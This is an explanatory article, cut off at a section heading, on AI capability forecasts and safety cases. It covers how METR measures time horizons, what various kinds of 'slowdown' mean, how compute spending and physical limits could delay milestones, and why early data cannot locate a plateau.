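# Downside scenarios and slowdowns in AI capability forecasts and safety cases

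## Capability forecasts, safety cases and what counts as a downside

A capability forecast is a dated statement, with or without probabilities, of what AI systems will be able to do. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. People use forecasts to plan for systems that do not exist yet, and safety cases to decide what to do with a system they have or are about to have. Both rest on some expected future, and a downside scenario is a future worse than expected for the decision at hand. For AI, the two obvious candidates are a slowdown, meaning a fall in the rate at which capabilities grow, and a burst of progress that outpaces the safeguards. Because these are opposites, which one counts as the downside depends on whose decision is at stake.

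### A forecast and a safety case

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an essay by a team member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, forecasts when AI systems will be able to do a month of software work (167 hours for a person new to the project). They will reach that point by the end of 2027 if progress continues at its pace since 2024, or by the end of 2029 at the slower pace since 2019. The essay also gives the end of 2028 as a median guess for when AI research will be automated.

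People invest based on statements like these. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the curve keeps climbing. Governments use forecasts to decide when to act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

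Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, from carmaking to healthcare, have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. A safety case has a top claim, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. In AI, a safety case usually informs the decision whether to release a system. Feakins and colleagues think that is too narrow. Aerospace engineers regard an engine as safe because of choices made throughout its design, including but not limited to testing, whereas AI developers tend to argue after the fact that their tests found no problem.

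Anthropic has made an argument of this kind about its own research. It set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its work enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by then. In August 2026 it reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Anyone who accepts that claim can also accept that the stronger measures are not yet due. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier version of this reasoning in its review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied more on a survey of model use than the survey's sample size and wording justified.

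### What the forecasts measure

Many forecasts start from inputs such as training compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Their effects multiply, so a developer that doubles its compute and also halves the compute needed for a given result gains as much as if it had only quadrupled its compute. Either input can change without the other. Bengio and colleagues note that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A forecaster who tracks only the size of training runs will miss those gains.

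*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's procedure, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, goes roughly like this. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it falls back on estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as predicting success from the logarithm of human task time.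 One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b · log₂(t/h)))

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

On METR's older set of tasks, for example, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) takes from METR's report. These two points give b as about 0.56, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, and the estimated chance of success on an eight-hour task is roughly 26%. The curve averages over very uneven performance. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the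 rest.

The measured series runs as follows.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

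The first five rows come from METR (2026), its January announcement of a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1. The last comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The January values predate 3 March, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. In April, Lee gave GPT-5 three hours, compared with 214 minutes in the January table. The difference is consistent with a modest downward correction, though rounding may explain some of it.

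On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is because only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of those. In November METR published an update with much longer tasks.

The horizon's doubling time depends on the start date of the measurement. METR's January figures put it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table roughly supports the 131-day figure. The horizon grew by a factor of 61 in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is just under six doublings, or one about every five months. The estimated growth rate seems more robust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human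 times included and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Even a model line that improved at a steady rate would appear to grow quickly in this series up to tasks of about 30 minutes and then slow down. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the fast growth since 2024 covers that easier range. METR's estimates are about 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o and about 40 minutes for o1, which was released in December 2024.

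### Five things called a slowdown

People use the word for at least five developments. The last two below are not slowdowns in the sense defined above, because capabilities can keep growing at full speed during both.

In the **scarcer inputs** scenario, developers run short of chips, electricity or data. Bengio and colleagues name data and energy as possible bottlenecks before 2030, and the METR essay mentions limits that might slow the growth of compute around that year. However, after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's investigators reported in November 2026 that they saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

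**Diminishing returns** occur when inputs keep growing but each addition yields less. In practice they overlap with scarcity, as in a forecast from the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*. According to the post, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and this rate would probably fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The reasoning seems to be that developers can quickly multiply a small budget, but a large one can grow only as fast as total compute spending.

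Developers or governments may choose to slow AI development. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Forecasters can't use trends in compute or benchmark scores to predict which side will prevail.

In a **slower adoption** scenario, models improve but people use them less than expected. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Differences that large between places with access to similar models can't come from the models. People use models less than expected partly because jobs are messier than benchmark tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,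 tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard set for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam treats such gaps as grounds to distrust the forecasts altogether. He argues that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a partial check. It estimates that agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October, and on 13% and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those two brackets gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grows on the same curves, from about 13 minutes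 to 16. Two points are weak support for a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the measured range. Still, it looks as if Naam could be right about OpenAI at 80% reliability and the people he criticises could be right at 50%.

Once models solve a test's hardest items, the test can't register further gains, so progress may continue unmeasured. Estimates near this ceiling are also very noisy and can be too high or too low. Lee takes the 5-to-66-hour interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to mean that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. Adding harder tasks helps only partly. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is becoming more difficult. The new tasks include open-ended ones that call for judgement, and models did badly on these. According to Newsroom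 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

A measure can also go flat while models keep improving, if it doesn't capture the source of the improvement. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text before any later training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period the time horizon rose from under four minutes to about six hours. The progress had come from later training and from models that reason before answering, so anyone who saw only the perplexity chart would have announced a plateau (a slowdown in which growth stops or nearly stops).

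### Whose downside

Suppose a real plateau arrives. Whether that is bad news depends on what someone had staked on the opposite.

| Decision | Capabilities plateau | Capabilities grow faster than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in data centres | Adverse: demand may fall short | Favourable |
| Count on AI systems to do safety research | Adverse: the extra researchers never arrive | Mixed: more labour, less time to check it |
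| Write regulation with little time | A relief | Adverse: rules lag behind the systems |
| Rely on a safety case that assumes weak models | A relief: the assumption lasts longer | Adverse: the assumption fails |

People tend to overlook the second row. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) by March 2028. A safety plan that relies on this researcher's help is at risk if capabilities stall just short of it, because the models already in use would still pose risks without the expected help to address them.

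Anthropic's August claim is a current example of the last row. METR's investigators estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Rodriguez, their best guess for the overall speed-up was about twofold, somewhere between 1.3 and 3, with about 80% of it due to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning for the 80% figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The range for the overall speed-up extends to both sides of the company's threshold, and the estimate describes October, two months after the claim. It therefore shows that the argument had little margin left, but not that the claim was false when Anthropic made it. The adverse scenario for this safety case was fast progress, which investors would have welcomed. Anthropic belongs in two rows of the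 table because it has both shareholders and a safety case.

### Predictions, conditional forecasts and scenarios

Statements about such futures come in three strengths, and the METR essay contains two of them. "My median is that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028" is a prediction. It gives even odds that the event happens by that date, taking into account every way the world might go, including pauses and shortages. The two dates for month-long tasks are conditional forecasts. Each applies only if a stated trend continues, so a break in the trend would not make the forecast wrong.

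To turn a conditional forecast into a prediction, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the condition is. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might give a 25% chance of a pause, an 80% chance of some capability by 2028 without a pause, and a 30% chance with one. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 68%, which is lower than the 80% a reader would get by assuming no pause.

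A conditional forecast also depends on its starting point, which is uncertain. From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a four-month doubling time reaches 167 hours in about May 2027. The date is October 2027 if the starting point is the bottom of METR's interval, and was July 2026 if it is the top. Measurement error alone therefore spreads the date over fifteen months, even if the trend holds.

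A scenario without a probability commits its author to less than a capability forecast or a safety case does. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that progress to 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically, but they do not say how likely each is, so no outcome within that range could prove them wrong. The scenarios are useless for betting, but a regulator can still use them for a stress test, which checks whether a plan survives an adverse change in its assumptions. They are quite useful for this because the regulator can ask what a draft rule would do in each scenario without first deciding how likely each one is. The regulator can't use them alone to decide how much money to spend or delay to accept to guard against the worst one.

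## Slowdowns caused by scarcer computing power

Computing power is probably easier to forecast than the other inputs to AI progress. Companies announce data centres years before they open and tell investors how much they intend to spend. Anyone who knows how capabilities respond to compute can turn those plans into dated forecasts of capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for METR's time horizons. It concludes that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will also grow half as fast. Given OpenAI's spending plans at the time, that would delay some milestones by years.

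### From compute to time horizon

The derivation assumes that a model's 50% time horizon depends only on its effective compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is the horizon, C is training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. F can be any smooth function. If g stands for a yearly growth rate, it follows that

g_Y = γ · (g_C + g_A)

The horizon's growth rate is γ times the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms, where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.

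The derivation also needs an account of where better algorithms come from. Economists often model research as effort that produces ideas, with ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whitfill and colleagues adopt this model and count only one kind of effort, experimental compute E, which is the compute researchers use to try things out:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ is how much extra experiments help and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments improve the algorithms faster, but better algorithms are harder to improve further. The growth rate settles at g_A = (λ/β) · g_E, where these two effects balance. The paper estimates that this adjustment has a half-life on the order of months at compute's current growth rate, and therefore leaves it out.

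If developers keep splitting their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at one rate g, and

g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

If γ is constant, the horizon's growth is then a constant times the growth of compute. The paper's evidence for a constant γ is that both the horizon and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Its estimate of γ is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. With λ/β at about 0.95, the whole constant is about 0.89, and the horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 fits this, which is mildly encouraging because the estimate of γ comes from other companies' models.

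For example, suppose the horizon is 4 hours and doubles every 7 months, the average pace in the 2019–2025 data. A work-month of 167 hours is 5.4 doublings away, or about 38 months. If compute growth halves, the doubling time rises to 14 months and reaching a work-month takes about 75 months.

In the paper's own projection, the slowdown comes later. The projection uses OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending will keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that and that compute per dollar will keep improving as before. Compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

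The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon, so more of its growth to a given length happens in the slow period. If the growth rate halves at some date, a milestone that was due one year later takes two years, and one that was due three years later takes six. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, were about 2.5 doublings apart, or 17 months at the old pace. For that gap to add three extra years of delay, growth has to fall to about a third of its old rate, which seems to be roughly what the 2025 plans implied.

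### A test on two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes, all built with nearly the same methods. With algorithms fixed, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same in both families. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does.

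A single slope for all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every point lay on parallel straight lines. However, the lines levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss (prediction error) raised R² to 0.949. A curve that was free to bend reached 0.972 and bent downwards.

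If the bend is real, each further increase in compute extends the horizon less, and a slowdown causes a longer delay. One-week tasks then arrive seven years late instead of two. The paper doesn't present its evidence as decisive, since it comes from only two families and shows some sign of this levelling off.

The test also covers only half the model. It holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show that experimental compute is what improves them. The historical record can't show this either, because OpenAI's staff also grew exponentially, by about 1.6 times a year, and a model that attributed some of the algorithmic progress to researchers would fit the same trends.

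More recent growth is hard to reconcile with a constant ratio. In METR's January figures, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, a 17-fold increase per year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year over 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With the constant at 0.89, compute would have had to grow about 25-fold a year to explain the horizon's growth. Part of the excess may be temporary, for instance because developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, or because models were crossing the range of tasks that Fithian found about equally hard. But AI may also have started to speed up AI research, which the model doesn't account for.

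### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without extra hardware. The model rules this out by assumption, because it doesn't include labour. An appendix adds labour by replacing E with E^(1−α) · L^α, where L is labour and α is about 0.67. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

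That small correction assumes labour grows only as fast as OpenAI's staff. AI agents could add labour much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. Usage is a poor measure of useful work, but if effective labour grew tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the loss from halved compute growth would be about 28% under the appendix's formula.

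Software progress could keep accelerating if software efficiency doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles, because each generation of AI researchers would then produce the next one faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that software progress accelerates after the initial boost from automating research. The values in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix imply a comparable number of 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64. At that value, AI researchers help, but ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, so in the long run algorithmic progress is again proportional to compute growth.

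The main question is how far cheap research labour can substitute for experiments. The value of 0.64 for this substitutability is well within Forethought's range. METR's investigators attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to its use of its own AI. If they are right, leaving labour out was a mistake, but their estimate doesn't show whether the substitutability is above or below 1.

### OpenAI's plans have grown

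The spending plans behind the projection are out of date. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the figure had risen to $750 billion by July. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a company presentation from the same month gave about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan cautions that the presentation covers "infrastructure" as well as compute, so some of the increase may come from a wider definition.

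A larger total shortens the delay only if it makes spending grow faster. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. For each total, the table uses the steady growth rate at which spending, starting from that figure, would add up to the total over five years. It also assumes that chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar each year, Epoch AI's historical figure, and applies the proportionality rule.

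| Spending, 2026–2030 | Spending growth per year | Compute growth per year | Horizon doubling time | From 4 hours to a work-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues | about 3× | about 4× | 7 months | 38 months |
| $856 billion | 1.65× | 2.1× | 13 months | 69 months |
| $750 billion | 1.57× | 2.0× | 14 months | 73 months |
| $600 billion | 1.45× | 1.9× | 15 months | 82 months |

The new plans therefore imply shorter delays. Growth falls to about half its old rate, compared with about a third under the 2025 plans. Growth still slows because $856 billion is too little to keep tripling a budget that starts at $50 billion. If OpenAI spends more of the money early, milestones before 2029 come sooner and growth afterwards is slower.

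OpenAI has not signed contracts for all of this spending. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein added up the company's disclosed contracts to $614 billion by 2030. That total assumes every contract runs on schedule, so delays or cancellations would lower it. Bernstein expects yearly spending under the contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031. If 2026 accounts for $50 billion, the next four years must average $141 billion, so spending would climb steeply at first and then nearly level off, as it did in the 2025 plans.

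The rest depends on revenue, which the July presentation projects will rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, even with revenue tripling to $105 billion that year. Whitfill and colleagues take compute as given, but customers pay for it partly because models keep improving. If progress disappointed, revenue and then compute would probably fall short too, making the slowdown worse than a calculation from the original plan suggests.

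Spending figures can also overstate the compute available for research. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% during 2026, whereas the projection assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper. Serving customers uses the same chips as research, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. That pressure may have eased since. In November, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

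### Longer waits for bigger projects

A company with enough money still has to wait for buildings, power and chips. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these waits would slow the growth of compute. Investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they are more likely to fund it in steps of about tenfold and look at the returns before each step. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects depend on slower suppliers.

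| What the project needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

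Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the wait for it. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits move the date to around 2035.

The effect may be smaller for several reasons. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, governments can push projects through, and better ways of predicting economic returns would let investors commit sooner. The central estimate is also uncertain. The essay's main argument gives a year per tenfold increase, but its discussion of uncertainty gives eight months and calls four months plausible. Developers can also shift compute from other uses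 into training, so Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years even if growth in total compute slowed.

So far there has been no slowdown at the leading companies. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Publications* put the growth of compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This counts against an early slowdown, but only weakly against a later one, because companies planned many of the sites that opened in 2026 at least a year or two earlier. Investors have been less cautious than the argument assumed. OpenAI's largest contracts run for five to eight years, so investors are not waiting to see the returns at each step. However, suppliers deliver the capacity in batches, and the companies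 may still cancel or postpone later batches.

Growth in the industry's new computing capacity has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which found no statistically significant sign of a further fall. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, about 15–20% at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world reach about 80% within five years. Their growth has to slow towards the world's rate well before they hold all the compute. Under the proportionality rule, a fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold annual growth would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to between ten and eleven months.

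### Physical limits to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* separately estimated four limits on how large a training run could get by the end of the decade, assuming developers were willing to pay.

| Limit | Largest feasible training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power for a single campus of 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power for a network across the US, 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
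| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4 and in line with growth of about fourfold a year. It expected power to run short first, then chips. To estimate the power needed, it scaled up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but more efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four and lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of two, and the work would be spread over three times as many days. The run would therefore need about 200 times Meta's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

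OpenAI's data centres had a total of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If it gets there, it will have more than 6 gigawatts well before 2030, though it will need much of that to serve customers. Power at the largest single site is rising more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

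Epoch AI's later work still concludes that growth can continue but gives more weight to funding. *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, called exponential growth likely to continue across all the main trends, and listed investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons it might not. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 article, once the leading developers have absorbed the compute that others now use, fourfold growth would require spending on data centres and chips to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that possible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, since even flat spending would add chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

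These two findings are compatible. The physical estimates describe what the world could build for a developer willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and the 2026 argument is that spending has to keep more than doubling each year. Forecasters trying to date a compute slowdown should therefore watch revenue and financing at least as closely as power supply.

### A sudden tenfold cut

So far compute has only grown more slowly, but a war, a supply failure or a treaty could take away compute that developers already have. The AI Futures Model simulates how progress unfolds as AI takes over AI research. In a version adapted in July 2026 to estimate the effect of such a loss, cutting a developer's research compute tenfold makes progress about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

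The "six times slower" figure comes from comparing two developers that reach the same milestone. One then holds its compute constant, while the other loses nine-tenths of its compute and holds the rest constant. The slowdown would be larger relative to the current trend, in which compute is still growing.

Most models of AI progress multiply all the compute ever spent on training by the quality of current software. That goes wrong for a sudden cut. If the modeller cuts the accumulated total by ten, the developer instantly loses capabilities it still has in its best model. If the modeller leaves the total alone, each new algorithm improves training that finished years ago, and the cut looks too mild. The July version avoids both errors by adding up training as it happens:

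K = ∫ T · S dt

The growth rate of capability, K, is T · S / K, where T is the rate at which the developer spends compute on training and S is the current efficiency of its software. When T falls tenfold, K is unchanged at first, but its growth rate drops to a tenth. Growth then partly recovers because software keeps improving while K barely changes. Eventually K grows at the same rate as S, which improves more slowly than before because researchers have less compute for experiments.

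One can write the long-run slowdown as

N = (p · 10^φ)^(1/(1+φ))

where p is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort and φ is how steeply software gets harder to improve. If φ is near zero, N is simply p. If φ is very large, N approaches the full ten. The reason is that a developer with a tenth of the hardware needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to improve further. The modellers' surveys and interviews suggest that ten times the experimental compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. With p at 2.5, a φ of about 1.7 reproduces the sixfold slowdown.

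The result depends on several simplifications. The model assumes that the developer cuts experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in equal proportion, though in practice it would protect whatever mattered most. It also assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same way across the whole tenfold range, and that progress is one continuous training run that never restarts from scratch. Developers sometimes restart, for example to use a new architecture, and doing so with a tenth of the compute would set them back much more. The modellers therefore think that a real cut would, if anything, slow progress more than they estimate. The largest uncertainty is how fast software is improving now.

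Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the slowdown is much milder if compute starts growing again after the cut. At fourfold growth a year, compute takes about 20 months to recover from a tenfold cut, and once the algorithms have adjusted, the horizon is 20 months behind where it would otherwise have been. If compute never grows again, horizon growth fades to zero under their rule, because nothing else in the model can sustain it. A forecast of a cut's effects therefore has to specify what happens to compute afterwards.

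The length of the delay also depends on when compute stops growing. With one forecaster's settings for the AI Futures Model, AI can take over a developer's coding in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, this happens in 2039 instead. If it stops at the start of 2029, this happens in March 2031, because by then the developer has most of the compute it needs.

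## Plateaus read from the shape of the trend

Forecasters can look for a slowdown in the capability trend itself, rather than predict one from its cause, as models of compute growth do. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked for one in METR's time horizons and found that growth had passed its turning point in June 2025. Within two weeks of their preprint's date, METR published a horizon more than three times as long as the ceiling their curve implied. Their curve was wrong, but it's doubtful that any curve could have located a ceiling from the data available then.

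### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. Logistic growth, the most familiar S-shaped kind, starts the same way and slows as it nears a ceiling. It follows the equation

dy/dt = k · (1 − y/L) · y

where y is the quantity, k its initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. The absolute gain per month is largest at the inflection point, where y is half of L. The ceiling is therefore twice the level at the inflection point.

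The table follows three imaginary time horizons, in minutes. All start at 4 minutes and at first double every five months.

| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 30 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 929 | 507 |
| 50 | 4,096 | 2,907 | 804 |
| 60 | 16,384 | 6,211 | 943 |

At month 30, the longest of the three horizons is only 25% above the shortest. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from about half its estimate to more than twice it, so measurements that uncertain couldn't distinguish the three horizons. By month 60, the longest is 17 times the shortest.

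Even perfect measurements may not show where a trend will level off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half the ceiling and only then slow down. (The exponential growth rate is multiplied by the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L, where y is the current value and L is the ceiling.) If a process works this way, every ceiling more than twice the latest value fits data from below the halfway point equally well, no matter how many measurements there are. A logistic fit to the same data produces a ceiling only because the logistic equation assumes that growth starts to slow from the beginning, and the early data don't support that assumption over the alternative. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) assumes logistic growth throughout and still gets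 an extremely wide range for the ceiling from early-to-middle data.

The errors also tend to put the plateau too early and too low. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the forecast, so a forecaster would have kept concluding that the turn was happening now. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and noisier data make this worse. The review advises forecasters to favour the fit with the highest ceiling.

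Oil is the best-known case. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others kept predicting an imminent peak, not always from fitted curves, while production continued to rise. They had plenty of data and a good reason to expect a peak eventually, since oil is finite.

METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own trend, warning on its website that small differences in the data can "yield wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* calls it "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau without any evidence that horizons are levelling off, but Ge and colleagues thought there was such evidence.

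### A turning point in June 2025

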